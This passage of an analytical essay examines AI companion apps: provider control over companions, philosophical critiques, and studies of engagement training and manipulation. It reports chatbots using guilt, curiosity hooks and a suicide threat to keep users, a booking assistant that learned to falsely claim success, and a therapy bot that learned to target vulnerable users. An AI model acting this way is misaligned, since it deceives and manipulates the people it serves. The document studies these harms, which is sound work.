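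The provider has what Lange calls "unilateral relationship revision power". It can change how the companion behaves, and it does so from outside the relationship, where Ruth can't hold it to account. If she complains to her companion about an update, she is complaining to something that didn't make the change. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and she isn't speaking to Cyrano.

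Lange objects to combining this power with a product designed to make people expect what they would expect of a friend. The power isn't wrong by itself, since novelists have as much power over their characters. He imagines a financial firm whose scripts lead clients to confide in their advisers and rely on them. The firm can't then say that it never promised anything, and a disclaimer in the contract wouldn't help. Lange argues that even if the firm gave notice of changes and paid fair compensation, it would be wrong to keep encouraging such personal reliance while remaining free to swap the advisers. By the same reasoning, designing a companion to encourage such reliance while keeping this power over it is pro tanto wrong, even if no update ever hurts anyone.

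Ruth knows that a company runs her companion, which might seem to undermine any expectation that it will stay the same. Lange answers that her expectations come from how the product treats her, not from what she believes about it. This is psychologically plausible, since the plea at bedtime made her feel guilty even though she knew better. But disappointing an expectation wrongs her only if the expectation is reasonable as well as natural. A tenant may feel after ten years that her flat is hers for life, but a friendly landlord hasn't wronged her by keeping the right to sell. He would have wronged her if he had kept telling her that it would always be her home. Lange's argument is therefore strongest against products that make this kind of promise, and Replika's slogan includes the words "Always here to listen and talk".

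The provider's power also has good uses. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o so flattering that it endorsed harmful ideas. The company withdrew the update within days, which would have been impossible if no one had control over the model. Lange can accept this, because a pro tanto wrong can be justified overall, but it suggests that the real problem is that providers are too little accountable for how they use their power.

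### Three consequences and three principles

Lange calls the first consequence "normative hollowing". Ruth tells her companion that her mother is ill, and it asks about her mother every evening. If Anne had done this and suddenly stopped, Ruth could reproach her, because Anne would have made a commitment. When an update ends the companion's questions, nobody in the conversation had made a commitment that could be broken.

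The second is "displaced vulnerability". When Ruth confides in Anne, Anne has usually confided in her too and must face her if she gossips. The provider decides how the companion treats what Ruth has said, but it has told her no secrets and never has to face her. Doctors also have power over vulnerable people, but their patients are usually ill when they arrive, whereas the provider has helped to make Ruth vulnerable. If the sale of Character.AI goes through, a company that users never chose will control the characters in which adults have confided.

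The last of the three is "structural irreconcilability". Anne can apologise for a betrayal and earn back Ruth's trust, but the altered Replika companions could not answer for the change when users tried to rebuild trust with them. On Lange's account, even restoring the old version was just another product decision. This is the least worrying of the three, because many users presumably wanted their companion back more than they wanted an apology.

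Lange proposes three design principles, which he thinks would make up for only part of what is missing:

- A provider should not let its companion make commitments that the provider is unwilling to stand behind, such as "I'll always be here for you".
- It should keep its commercial interests apart from its power over established relationships. This could mean independent review of updates, compulsory notice of changes to how the companion behaves, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.
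- If it can't guarantee continuity, it should either stop implying it or soften the loss, with advance notice, a period in which users can opt out, help when a service closes, and chat histories that users can take elsewhere.

Portable histories may help less than they seem to. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) describes earlier research in which people doubted whether a companion was still the same after a transfer.

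A weaker version of the argument covers general assistants. Lange thinks that a provider that can foresee people using its assistant as a companion must either design the assistant to steer away from such relationships or accept the obligations that come with allowing them. Whether the law should enforce any of these duties is a separate question.

### A companion on Ruth's own computer

Ruth could download a model whose weights are public and run her companion at home. Earp and colleagues point out that better open models and small, powerful computers are making this practical. Nobody else could then change her companion, raise its price or sell her secrets to a new owner. Lange says his objection would not apply to such a companion if the user controls what it is like.

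The companion at home escapes the complaint about power, but perhaps not everything that Lange attributes to that power. When it asks after Ruth's mother, still nobody in the conversation has taken on a commitment. That is exactly how Lange defines normative hollowing, and here it happens without a provider. He insists that the hollowing comes from the provider's position and not from anything the AI lacks, but the example suggests that it comes at least partly from there being no one in the companion who could make a promise.

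Running the companion at home also gives Ruth the power to revise it. If it tells her that she was unkind to her sister, she can edit it until it stops, which makes her less likely to hear something unwelcome. If the model had learned to plead when people leave, it would keep pleading until she changed it, even though no company would profit. For most people, the practical question is whether a provider will keep old versions available, as Luka eventually did for its earlier customers.

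### Autonomy and other people

Most accounts of autonomy start with a person's own desires and how she came by them. Feminist philosophers, in work that Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), argue that this leaves out too much, because social conditions also help to make a person self-governing. On the modest version of this relational account, people need others to develop and keep the abilities that autonomy requires. A woman whose husband has told her for years that she is stupid may stop trusting her own judgement, and leaving her alone will not restore that trust. Marina Oshana defends a stronger version, on which power over one's own life is part of autonomy itself, so a contented wife is not autonomous if her husband can overrule her whenever he likes, even if he never does.

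The modest version can count in favour of a companion. If talking to one helps the woman trust her judgement again, it has made her more autonomous. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *The Code That Binds Us*, say that relational autonomy helped inspire shared decision-making in medicine, where the doctor contributes medical knowledge and the patient her values and circumstances. They suggest that AI assistants could work with users in a similar way instead of deciding for them.

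Oshana's version gives Lange less support than it may seem to, because the provider controls the companion, not Ruth, who can change jobs or visit her sister without the provider's permission. The provider's power over her life becomes serious only if the companion is most of what she has. The same update might annoy a woman with six close friends and devastate a woman with none. Relational accounts therefore give critics a reason to examine what other support a user has, which defenders of choice tend to treat as secondary.

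### Cruel companionship

Muldoon and Parke (2025) begin *Cruel companionship* by arguing that as public funding for mental health care and community life has shrunk, companies have started selling lonely people a private remedy for a shared problem. They accuse Luka of aiming its advertising at lonely men and people with childhood trauma.

The title of Muldoon and Parke's paper adapts "cruel optimism", the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant's term for an attachment to something that promises happiness but gets in the way of it. They think companions work like this for some users. Constant affirmation makes the companion hard to leave, while its developer alone controls its personality and price. A user who gets used to a companion that causes no friction may also stop practising the skills that human relationships require. Muldoon and Parke call this an "engagement–wellbeing paradox", in which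 a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it claims to relieve.

Muldoon and Parke also object that many companions are feminine, always available and never annoyed, and that some apps let users choose a companion's ethnicity the way they choose its hairstyle. They argue that this repeats old stereotypes of women and racial minorities as natural servants, and may lead users to expect the same deference from real women. This criticism applies even if the user is thriving, because it concerns how she learns to treat other people.

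The business argument doesn't by itself show that companions are cruel, since an optician also profits from a problem that his product doesn't cure. Glasses would be cruel if wearing them made people's eyesight worse, so the charge against companions depends on whether they keep people from company they would otherwise have had. This may be true of Ruth, whose friends still ring, but it is much less likely to be true of someone housebound who had nobody. Muldoon and Parke accept that the dynamic does not affect every user, though they also call it a structural feature of the apps.

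### What Ruth owes herself

van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that Ruth wrongs herself. They start from an example by the philosopher Stephen Darwall. If a man is standing on your foot, you don't need to win his sympathy or show that the world would be better if he moved. You can simply demand that he move. In making the demand, you treat him as someone who can understand that you have a right to make it, and he treats you the same way by taking it seriously. Respect between moral equals has to run in both directions.

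A chatbot can't return this respect, because it has no moral attitudes. A person who treats it as an equal grants it an authority over her that it can't recognise in her, which van der Rijt and his co-authors regard as a kind of submission. They compare it to the legend that Caligula tried to make his horse Incitatus a consul and have the senators heed its "opinions". They see little wrong with asking a chatbot for the weather forecast, but think companions are the worst case because their purpose is to be treated as equals. They object even if a companion makes its user happier, because they think putting one's interests above one's dignity is itself a failure of self-respect.

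Unlike Caligula's senators, Ruth is not being forced, and that difference matters. People also say "please" to babies and talk to their dogs without lowering themselves. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that many users are consciously playing make-believe, but reply that companies sell companions as real sources of friendship and that even savvy users may sometimes fall for the illusion. Their objection is therefore plausible at some moments, such as when Ruth stays up because her companion begs her to and so treats its demand as though it had a claim on her. It is not plausible at others, such as when she tells it about her day, because this grants it no authority.

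Their worry is also in tension with Muldoon and Parke's worry that companions are too servile. It is hard to see how Ruth could generally be submitting to a companion that never refuses her, though she might submit to it on some evenings and have it serve her on others.

### Favouritism and shared history

In *Close Personal Relationships with People and Artifacts?*, Symons and Sanwoolu argue that even if companions cured loneliness and people preferred them, the special obligations that people have to one another would still be missing. A mother whose daughter has forgotten her lunch may take it to school and give it all to her, even if other children there are hungry. Sharing it equally would let her daughter down. Symons and Sanwoolu think this favouritism is part of what makes her a mother rather than a fair-minded official.

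They give two reasons why software can't take part in such relationships. The first is that people are finite. Anne has only so many evenings, so she gives something up when she spends one with Ruth. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an AI called Samantha, then learns that she is talking to thousands of other people at the same time. She gives up nothing by talking to him. The second reason is that human love draws some of its meaning from growing older together, which software doesn't do.

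Designers could limit how many people a companion talks to, or make it age. Symons and Sanwoolu reply that a friend must also judge when loyalty should give way to fairness. They imagine a "Parentbot" that treats each of its huge number of children as the favourite, even when they compete. Similarly, Ruth and a stranger could apply for the same job, and the same model could tell both of them that it was on their side.

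Their other reason is that machine learning trains a system to improve a single score, so it must measure loyalty, fairness and everything else on one scale. This is less convincing, because a system's training doesn't settle how it weighs things afterwards. Natural selection, for example, favoured whatever left the most descendants, yet it produced people who struggle over whether to break a promise.

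The argument about what a friend gives up is harder to dismiss. Anne's evening means something to Ruth partly because Anne could have spent it elsewhere, and better software wouldn't change that. Shared history is also more fragile with an AI companion. After an update, the companion can still mention the night Ruth's father died, but the model that answered her that night may have been replaced.

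None of this makes it wrong for Ruth to talk to a companion after Anne has gone home. Symons and Sanwoolu think that isolated people who can't find human company are probably better off with one. But they identify something Ruth would lose if the companion replaced Anne, and that gives her a reason to keep seeing Anne.

### A lower bar

Manzini and colleagues ask only what would make a relationship with an AI assistant, including a companion, inappropriate. They take four values from human relationships, including benefit, growth and autonomy. The relationship should benefit the user, or at least not consistently burden her more than it helps. It should leave her room to grow, which she may not have if the AI always agrees with her. It should also respect her autonomy, so developers shouldn't deliberately make her emotionally dependent, or exploit her if she becomes dependent.

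The fourth value is care, and it applies mainly to developers. Manzini and colleagues imagine a visually impaired man who turns down a programme that would help him get around the city, because his AI assistant already does this. If the company then withdraws the assistant, he is left without that help. They argue that developers who let users depend on an assistant must take steps to protect those users if the service ends. This duty is close to Lange's principle of continuity, but it rests on the user's need, whether or not anyone led him to expect a friend.

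Manzini and colleagues admit that their values come from Western ethics, and that people may want an AI because it offers something different from human companionship. They leave each user to decide what kind of relationship, if any, she wants with an AI.

### One idea of a good life?

One reply to arguments about the worth of relationships is that some people don't want the life philosophers recommend. Hermits and contented recluses have always done without much company, and a defender of choice will say that this is no one else's business. The reply is strongest against van der Rijt and his co-authors, who would call Ruth's conduct a violation of her dignity even if it were voluntary and did her good. Many people who value dignity would say it lies in her right to decide such things for herself.

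However, Symons and Sanwoolu can think that Ruth is missing something valuable without wanting to take her companion away. Muldoon and Parke's argument supports spending more on community life at least as well as it supports restricting anyone. Somebody risks imposing one idea of the good life on Ruth when they act on such a view against her wishes, for example by making her companion nag her to join a choir. Even Manzini and colleagues' modest standard carries some of this risk, because whoever applies it has to decide what counts as growth.

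Lange holds the provider to expectations that its own product creates, so the objection doesn't depend on a theory of the good life. It applies even to some people who want nothing like a human friend. Manzini and colleagues quote a Replika user who was glad not to have to deal with a partner's family, children or friends: "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." Describing the rewards of mutual obligation probably wouldn't persuade this user. But the user was wrong about being in control, because Luka could change Replika, as it did in February 2023.

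## Whether companion products manipulate, and whether it works

Luka changed Replika deliberately, and its users noticed at once. A provider can also change a companion gradually, without anyone deciding how it should behave, by favouring replies that keep people talking. This could lead Ruth's companion to beg her to stay, even if nobody at the company wrote a plea. Several companies have described how they train chatbots to hold people's attention, and researchers have tested what companion apps do when a user tries to leave.

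### How a plea can arise without an author

Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, published a simple version of the method in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers began by measuring engagement. They took 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a chatbot's reply, and labelled each reply by what the user did next. In the simplest labelling scheme, a reply counted as engaging if the user answered it and unengaging if the conversation stopped there.

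They then trained a reward model, a second program that predicts the label. It estimates the probability that the user will write back, given the reply and the conversation before it:

R(reply) = P(user answers | reply, conversation so far)

The app uses these estimates to choose what to say. Each time the user sends a message, the chatbot drafts four replies, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

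Suppose Ruth writes that she is off to bed, and the drafts score as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Draft reply | Estimated chance that Ruth answers |
|---|---|
| "Sleep well." | 10% |
| "Good night. I hope work is easier tomorrow." | 20% |
| "Already? It's not even midnight." | 35% |
| "Wait, there's something I've been meaning to tell you." | 70% |

The app sends the last one because replies like it have tended to get answers. Nobody told the app to keep Ruth up, and the reward model doesn't represent whether she should be asleep. If the provider then trains the chatbot on the winning replies, it will draft more like them, and the new conversations can be used in the next round of training.

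When Chai tested reward models on groups of its users, conversations became up to 70% longer. The model that retained users best raised the share of new users still using the app after thirty days by 30%. Much of this may have happened without manipulation. Irvine and colleagues found that adding a one-second delay to replies made conversations 3% shorter, so conversation length partly reflects the quality of the app.

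A model that predicted whether people would write back made conversations 24% longer and raised thirty-day retention by 12%. A model that predicted whether people would accept a reply without asking for a different one raised retention more, by 25%, though it made conversations only 4% longer. A provider that depends on subscriptions therefore has some reason not to make conversations as long as possible.

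### What the measure rewards

A reward model trained to favour long conversations learns to reward whatever tends to precede them, whether or not it causes them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses the chats of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few months. After a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a message in which the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience, it was more than 50% longer. People who are falling in love probably talk for longer anyway, so these figures don't establish that romantic messages prolong conversations. But a reward model trained on such logs would still score those messages highly.

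Training can also make a companion curt rather than clingy, depending on what the provider measures. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes chatbots trained to earn "love" reactions, which users generally give as a conversation is ending. Although nobody programmed this behaviour either, these chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as before and said "bye!" more often. The most heavily trained one said goodbye even to someone typing gibberish.

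Approval is a risky measure because some people approve of what harms them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted by something like drugs or theft, and rewarded it for encouraging them. The chatbot gave sensible advice at first, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them. In another setting, a booking assistant learned to say falsely that a booking had gone through, because users marked it down for admitting an error.

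Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the therapy users reward bad advice. The chatbot learned to recognise and encourage these users while still advising almost everyone else properly. The researchers had made the vulnerable users fairly easy to spot by giving them backgrounds that hinted they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Real people's vulnerabilities are harder to spot, but a companion that has talked to someone every night for a year has far more information about them. If companions do behave this way, a researcher who opens a new account and chats for five minutes will probably miss it.

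Meta has used a more elaborate form of engagement training on the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive models. Paid annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. The team also trained models to predict users' behavior, including whether they would write again within ten minutes, and used some of these predictions to help pick training examples.

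In week-long tests on randomly chosen users, seven of the eight models that Meta released to the public increased engagement. The largest increases were 8.8% in how regularly people used the characters and 19.4% in how much active users used them. Some of the increase came from features that few people would call manipulative, such as letting characters send pictures.

The engineers also learned not to rely too heavily on their reward model, which predicted people's reactions. On conversations from real users, it scored the twelfth model's replies higher than its predecessor's 71% of the time, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had become better at scoring well on the reward model than at pleasing people. Nie and colleagues avoided training directly on the predictions of user behaviour for a similar reason. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when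 the chatbot was thanking them and saying good night, so a model trained on those ratings would learn to flatter.

Nie and colleagues list the main features they monitored in replies, including length, emojis, preachiness and needless refusals. The list doesn't include pressure on users to stay. The characters may not have exerted any, but the team would have had trouble noticing if they had.

### Twelve hundred goodbyes

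De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp looked for such pressure in six companion apps and found pleas like the one Ruth's companion sends her. They had a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times on each app. Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics.

On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used at least one tactic. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. On the sixth app, Flourish, which its makers designed for mental health and wellness, none of the 200 replies used one.

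Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although it is the company that published a method for prolonging conversations. The researchers reached its chatbots through a programming interface, which may not behave exactly like the app, and Chai may have changed its methods since 2023. Still, the result is a reason not to infer manipulation from engagement training alone.

The figure of 37% depends on a broad definition of manipulation. The most common tactic, found in 128 replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?" Another 74 replies pressed the user to answer a question. Hosts say similar things to departing guests, and few guests would call it manipulation. The two researchers agreed closely on how to categorize the replies, but this shows only that they both applied the same definition, which they had written themselves.

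A stricter count might include only the replies in which the companion claimed to be hurt, held the user back or ignored the goodbye. There were at most 141 of these, or about one goodbye in seven. Even some of these are debatable, because the researchers picked popular characters at random on three of the apps, and people may choose a vampire character because he does things like seize a visitor's wrist. The plea to Ruth is one of the 79 replies in which the companion claimed to be hurt.

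These rates describe brief chats with strangers. They could be too low for long-standing users if companions use the tactics more as a relationship develops, or too high if users correct the behavior. Only users who say they are leaving encounter the tactics. In a preliminary study of three apps, De Freitas and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye, and that goodbyes were more common after longer conversations.

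### What people did next

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot they had built. Participants then chose one of three prewritten goodbyes and received either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies from the audit. They could then leave immediately or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand that they would pay for the extra time, so the pay could not have motivated anyone to stay.

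In a later experiment, 1,137 people each read a short exchange on an imaginary app that included one of the same replies, then rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Replies using it, of 1,000 in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| A hint of something more to say | 58 | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
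| Grabbing the user's arm | 50 | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demanding an answer | 74 | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 128 | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| A plea of need | 79 | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 12 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

(Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic, and the neutral farewell was a little colder in the later experiment.)

All five tactics kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective was the curiosity hook, where Jessie said she wanted to say one more thing before the person left. The plea of need was the weakest, keeping people about 26 seconds longer than the farewell. Ruth's forty minutes are far longer than anything the experiment measured.

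Participants also rated how they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity explained the effect of the hook. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages after every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, perhaps because angry participants were sending a quick rebuke. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the effects. Of the people who kept typing, three-quarters told Jessie again that they were leaving.

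The result for enjoyment doesn't support the claim, which a defender of users' choice might make, that people stayed because they were having a good time. However, people are not always good at reporting why they did something, and an analysis that links their ratings to their behaviour afterwards cannot prove what caused it.

The result for guilt is awkward for critics, because the case against the plea has rested largely on guilt that Ruth does not deserve. De Freitas and colleagues had expected little guilt after 15 minutes with an unfamiliar companion. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) explains such pleas as triggers for the urge to look after someone, and predicts that they will work better on people who are attached to the companion. This prediction is untested but plausible, since most people would find it harder to walk out on a tearful friend than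 on a tearful stranger.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the hook works better after a longer chat. They randomly assigned 1,160 adults to talk to Jessie for five or fifteen minutes, and the hook worked equally well in both groups. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged. The hook evidently works without a relationship, but the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of a plea after a year.

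A more basic difference is that Ruth had decided to go to bed, whereas the researchers told the paid participants that their time was up and had them send a goodbye. Some participants may have had nowhere else to be. It is also polite to answer someone who says she has one more thing to say, and in every reply to the hook that the researchers examined, the participant wanted to know what it was. The experiment shows that a chatbot can get people to reply after they have said goodbye, but it is weaker evidence that a chatbot can overcome a real decision to leave.

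### What it costs the company

People who read the plea of need or saw the chatbot grab the user's arm were much more inclined to quit the app than people who read the neutral farewell. They were also more inclined to complain to others and to say that the company deserved to be sued. A provider that follows its customers' reactions therefore has a commercial reason to remove such messages, and a defender of user choice can fairly say that the market gives users some protection.

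The protection fails against the curiosity hook, which was by far the most effective tactic but made people no more likely to say they would quit, complain or want the company sued. Participants rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but evidently did not hold that against the company. If real customers react the same way, a provider that drops the tactics that annoy people and keeps the ones that make them stay will end up using fewer pleas and more hooks. However, participants were rating an imaginary app, and people often stay with products they say they would leave.

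A reward model trained to predict whether users write back would also favour the hook. Users sent an average of 3.60 messages after it and 0.23 after a kind farewell, a difference large enough that the model would very likely learn it. De Freitas and colleagues did not find out how the tactics got into the apps. The explanation from training depends on such replies scoring higher than kind farewells, and their experiment gives evidence that they would.

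### Breaking up

Saying goodbye is harder for people who have had a companion for months than for people who have just met Jessie. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had begun romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. The participants had used products including Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT.

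One woman's companion on Character.AI called her an idiot and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it said it would kill itself if she left. She knew it was not a real person, but the threat frightened her so much that she is afraid to try another AI relationship. While another woman was visiting her boyfriend, her companion sent phone notifications asking why she was with a person instead of with it. A third decided to delete Replika after her exams, but its farewell made her wonder whether she should.

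Some companions acted as if they needed care. One woman told her companion every morning that she loved him, and he kept asking whether she meant it. When a student complained that he was tired of studying, his companion said it was now worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he began asking it what was wrong. Participants told Chen and Hiniker that they felt obliged to care for their companions. That feeling is guilt, or something close to it, which was missing from the experiment with Jessie.

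A 23-year-old woman gave the clearest example of a companion's behavior leading to payment. Her companion blocked her when they argued, and she had to win him back. She said that arguing quickly used up her free daily messages, after which she had to pay. Chen and Hiniker call this kind of feature a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", one that exploits people's impulse to build and tend relationships to get them to act in ways that benefit the product instead of themselves.

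They conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. But they interviewed users, not designers, so the interviews are better evidence of what the companions did than of why. The companion that threatened suicide was a character that another user had written, based on someone in a book who had a mental illness, and the threat may have come from the story. The app's owner gained from the quarrel about the free messages, but that doesn't show the company planned it.

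Sixteen people are too few to show how common any of this is, especially as Chen and Hiniker approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Six of the 16 relationships had ended, including the one with the suicide threat, so even very bad behavior by a companion does not always stop a user from leaving.

### Advice with a hidden purpose

Manipulation could do more than keep someone in a chat. A companion they trust could also influence what they buy or how they treat their sister. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu et al., 2025) tested this kind of influence on 233 people, using AI advisers rather than companions. Participants considered imaginary dilemmas about either money or emotional difficulties. Each dilemma had four options, one that the researchers considered best and three that they considered harmful.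 Participants rated the options, discussed them with an adviser, and then rated them again.

The researchers told one adviser to act in the user's interest and gave another a hidden aim of steering the user towards a harmful option. A third had the same kind of aim and a list of established psychological tactics. In the emotional dilemmas, people shifted to a harmful option 42.3% of the time with the second adviser and 41.5% with the third, compared with 12.8% with the honest one. In the financial dilemmas, they did so about 60% of the time with the manipulative advisers. The paper gives the honest adviser's financial figure as 28.3% in one place and 35.8% in another, but the difference is large either way.

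The list of tactics made little difference to how often people shifted, so a company would not need expertise in psychology to do this. Most people also found the misleading advisers helpful. In the emotional dilemmas, 86% called the second adviser helpful and 76% the third, compared with 87% for the honest one, and fewer than one in ten mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive. The adviser with the list of tactics mostly tried to make people feel good, and used guilt trips in only about 5% of its replies in the emotional dilemmas.

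This should worry people who expect manipulation to look like the plea at bedtime. If the company behind Ruth's companion wanted to sell her a mattress, flattery and good humour would probably work better than begging, and she might well give the conversation five stars. The trial does not show that any company does this, because Sabour and colleagues instructed the advisers to manipulate. Participants also didn't have to live with their choices, and people might be more careful with their own money. The researchers screened out people whose physical or mental health might have made the experiment distressing, and people in distress might be less careful.

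### What each account of manipulation can claim

Klenk's account, which defines manipulation as indifference to whether someone sees reasons for what she does, fits the training methods best. Chai's basic reward model scores a reply by how likely the user is to answer it, whatever her reason for answering. But it would score a good joke highly on the same grounds, so on this account, saying that engagement-trained companions manipulate their users is a much milder accusation than it sounds.

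If manipulation must be hidden, the adviser trial is the best evidence of it, because few people in the emotional dilemmas suspected anything. The farewell tactics fit that definition less well, because people rated all five as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

The curiosity hook, unlike the plea of need, is a trick only if the companion has nothing in particular to say. If a chatbot uses the hook because people respond to it, it will presumably have to make something up when they do.

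Pressure is clearest in the interviews, especially in the suicide threat. In the experiment, many people kept replying politely while repeating that they were leaving. This suggests some pressure, though they could have ended the conversation just by pressing a button.

Noggle holds that manipulation leads people into mistakes, so establishing it requires evidence that people went wrong by their own standards. The adviser trial comes closest, but it found only that people moved away from the option the researchers thought best. Nobody has shown that the extra minute with Jessie was a mistake for anyone.

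Cohen's account counts typical features of manipulation instead of requiring any one of them. On that account, the suicide threat is about as clear a case of manipulation as a chatbot could produce, and the remark about leaving so soon barely qualifies. A critic who relies on the 37% figure is counting both kinds.

### What Flourish suggests

Flourish's chatbot used none of the six tactics in 200 goodbyes, so a companion app can let people leave without them, even if a provider says clinginess comes with the technology. The result doesn't show why Flourish differed from the other apps. Flourish might instruct its chatbot not to cling, train it on something other than engagement, or just lack the melodramatic characters common on other apps. People may also want something different from a wellness app than from Character.AI.

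The rate also varied among the other five apps. PolyBuzz, Talkie, Character.AI and Chai all offer a large choice of characters, yet the rate on PolyBuzz was more than twice that on Character.AI and more than four times that on Chai. A provider can therefore probably reduce the behaviour a good deal without turning its product into a wellness app, though the differences show only that some providers have much less of it than others.

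Meta's engineers found that their characters overused phrases such as "OMG" and "mind blown", and cut repetitive phrases by 60%. A provider could presumably search for "please don't leave" in the same way. The provider would have to keep checking, because when Williams and colleagues used a language model to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data, their chatbot sometimes learned subtler ways to manipulate people.

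## Whether users benefit and endorse their attachment

Whether a companion tricks Ruth into staying up doesn't determine whether it does her good over the year. The choice view gains support if users benefit, and more if they stand by the attachment when they think it over. It needs neither, but its defenders usually say that companions help people. The preference-shaping view gains support if people come to want a companion more while enjoying it less, or while their lives get no better. The evidence on benefit and endorsement matters least to the manipulation view, which doesn't rest mainly on whether users are better off.

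Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from a thing, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but a gambler can strongly want to play a slot machine he no longer enjoys. Endorsement differs from both, since a smoker can like and want his cigarettes and still wish he had never started.

### Relief from loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that companions help. In one experiment, the researchers measured people's loneliness before and after a single session in which each person talked to an AI companion, talked to another person, watched YouTube videos or did nothing. Talking to the companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. In another experiment, people who used a companion for seven days kept getting relief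 throughout. The relief seemed to depend mainly on whether the chatbot made people feel heard, and less on how competently it handled the conversation.

Participants also underestimated how much the companion would help them. Defenders of choice can use this finding, because it suggests that people who have never tried a companion are poor judges of what others get from one.

However, the person in the single-session experiment was a stranger, and Ruth has friends. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes a study in which texting an AI companion every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen human peer, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. The same review describes a six-week study in which college students assigned a wellness companion improved in emotional and general well-being compared with students who were not.

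Users can also feel relief right after a chat but grow lonelier over a year, just as an afternoon nap relieves tiredness but regular napping can disrupt sleep at night. Researchers have to follow people for longer to find out whether companions have this effect, and most who have done so did not assign participants to use a companion or go without one.

### Heavy users and lonely users

Users who rely heavily on companions are often unhappy. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports on a survey in which Character.AI users with few social ties who sought emotional support from chatbots had lower well-being. The chatbots may have lowered their well-being, as the headline suggests, but unhappy people may also seek more support, or something else may cause both. For example, someone who loses a job might see less of their friends,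 feel worse and talk to a companion more, which would make the companion seem harmful even if it had no effect.

Surveying the same people repeatedly helps a little in establishing causation, because a cause has to come before its effect. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. On a single question about emotional isolation, people who increased their use of social chatbots later became lonelier. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but there was no clear sign that chatbot use made people feel less connected. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn calls the finding that chatbots may worsen loneliness the more surprising of the two. It is also less secure than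 the finding that people who feel less connected turn to chatbots, because it depends on which questions the researchers used.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were deeply involved with their chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues read this as a sign that companions crowd out human company. But they measured all three in the same survey, so people with nobody to see could equally have turned to chatbots. Involvement at the first survey did not directly predict well-being a year later, and the indirect links were very small. Nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, and the heaviest users were the least likely to return.

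Two other results from that survey are easier to interpret. Of the 439 people who came back, 108 had stopped using chatbots, so many users can evidently leave. Among the 331 who continued, the number who described their chatbots in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The preference-shaping view predicts this kind of change, but the survey had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change the product caused.

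### What random assignment adds

If researchers assign chatbots at random, each group will include roughly equal numbers of people who are about to lose a job, for example. Any later difference between the groups must then come from the chatbots or from chance. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers randomized, which matters a good deal in the best-known trial.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They did not randomize how long people talked, and no group went without a chatbot.

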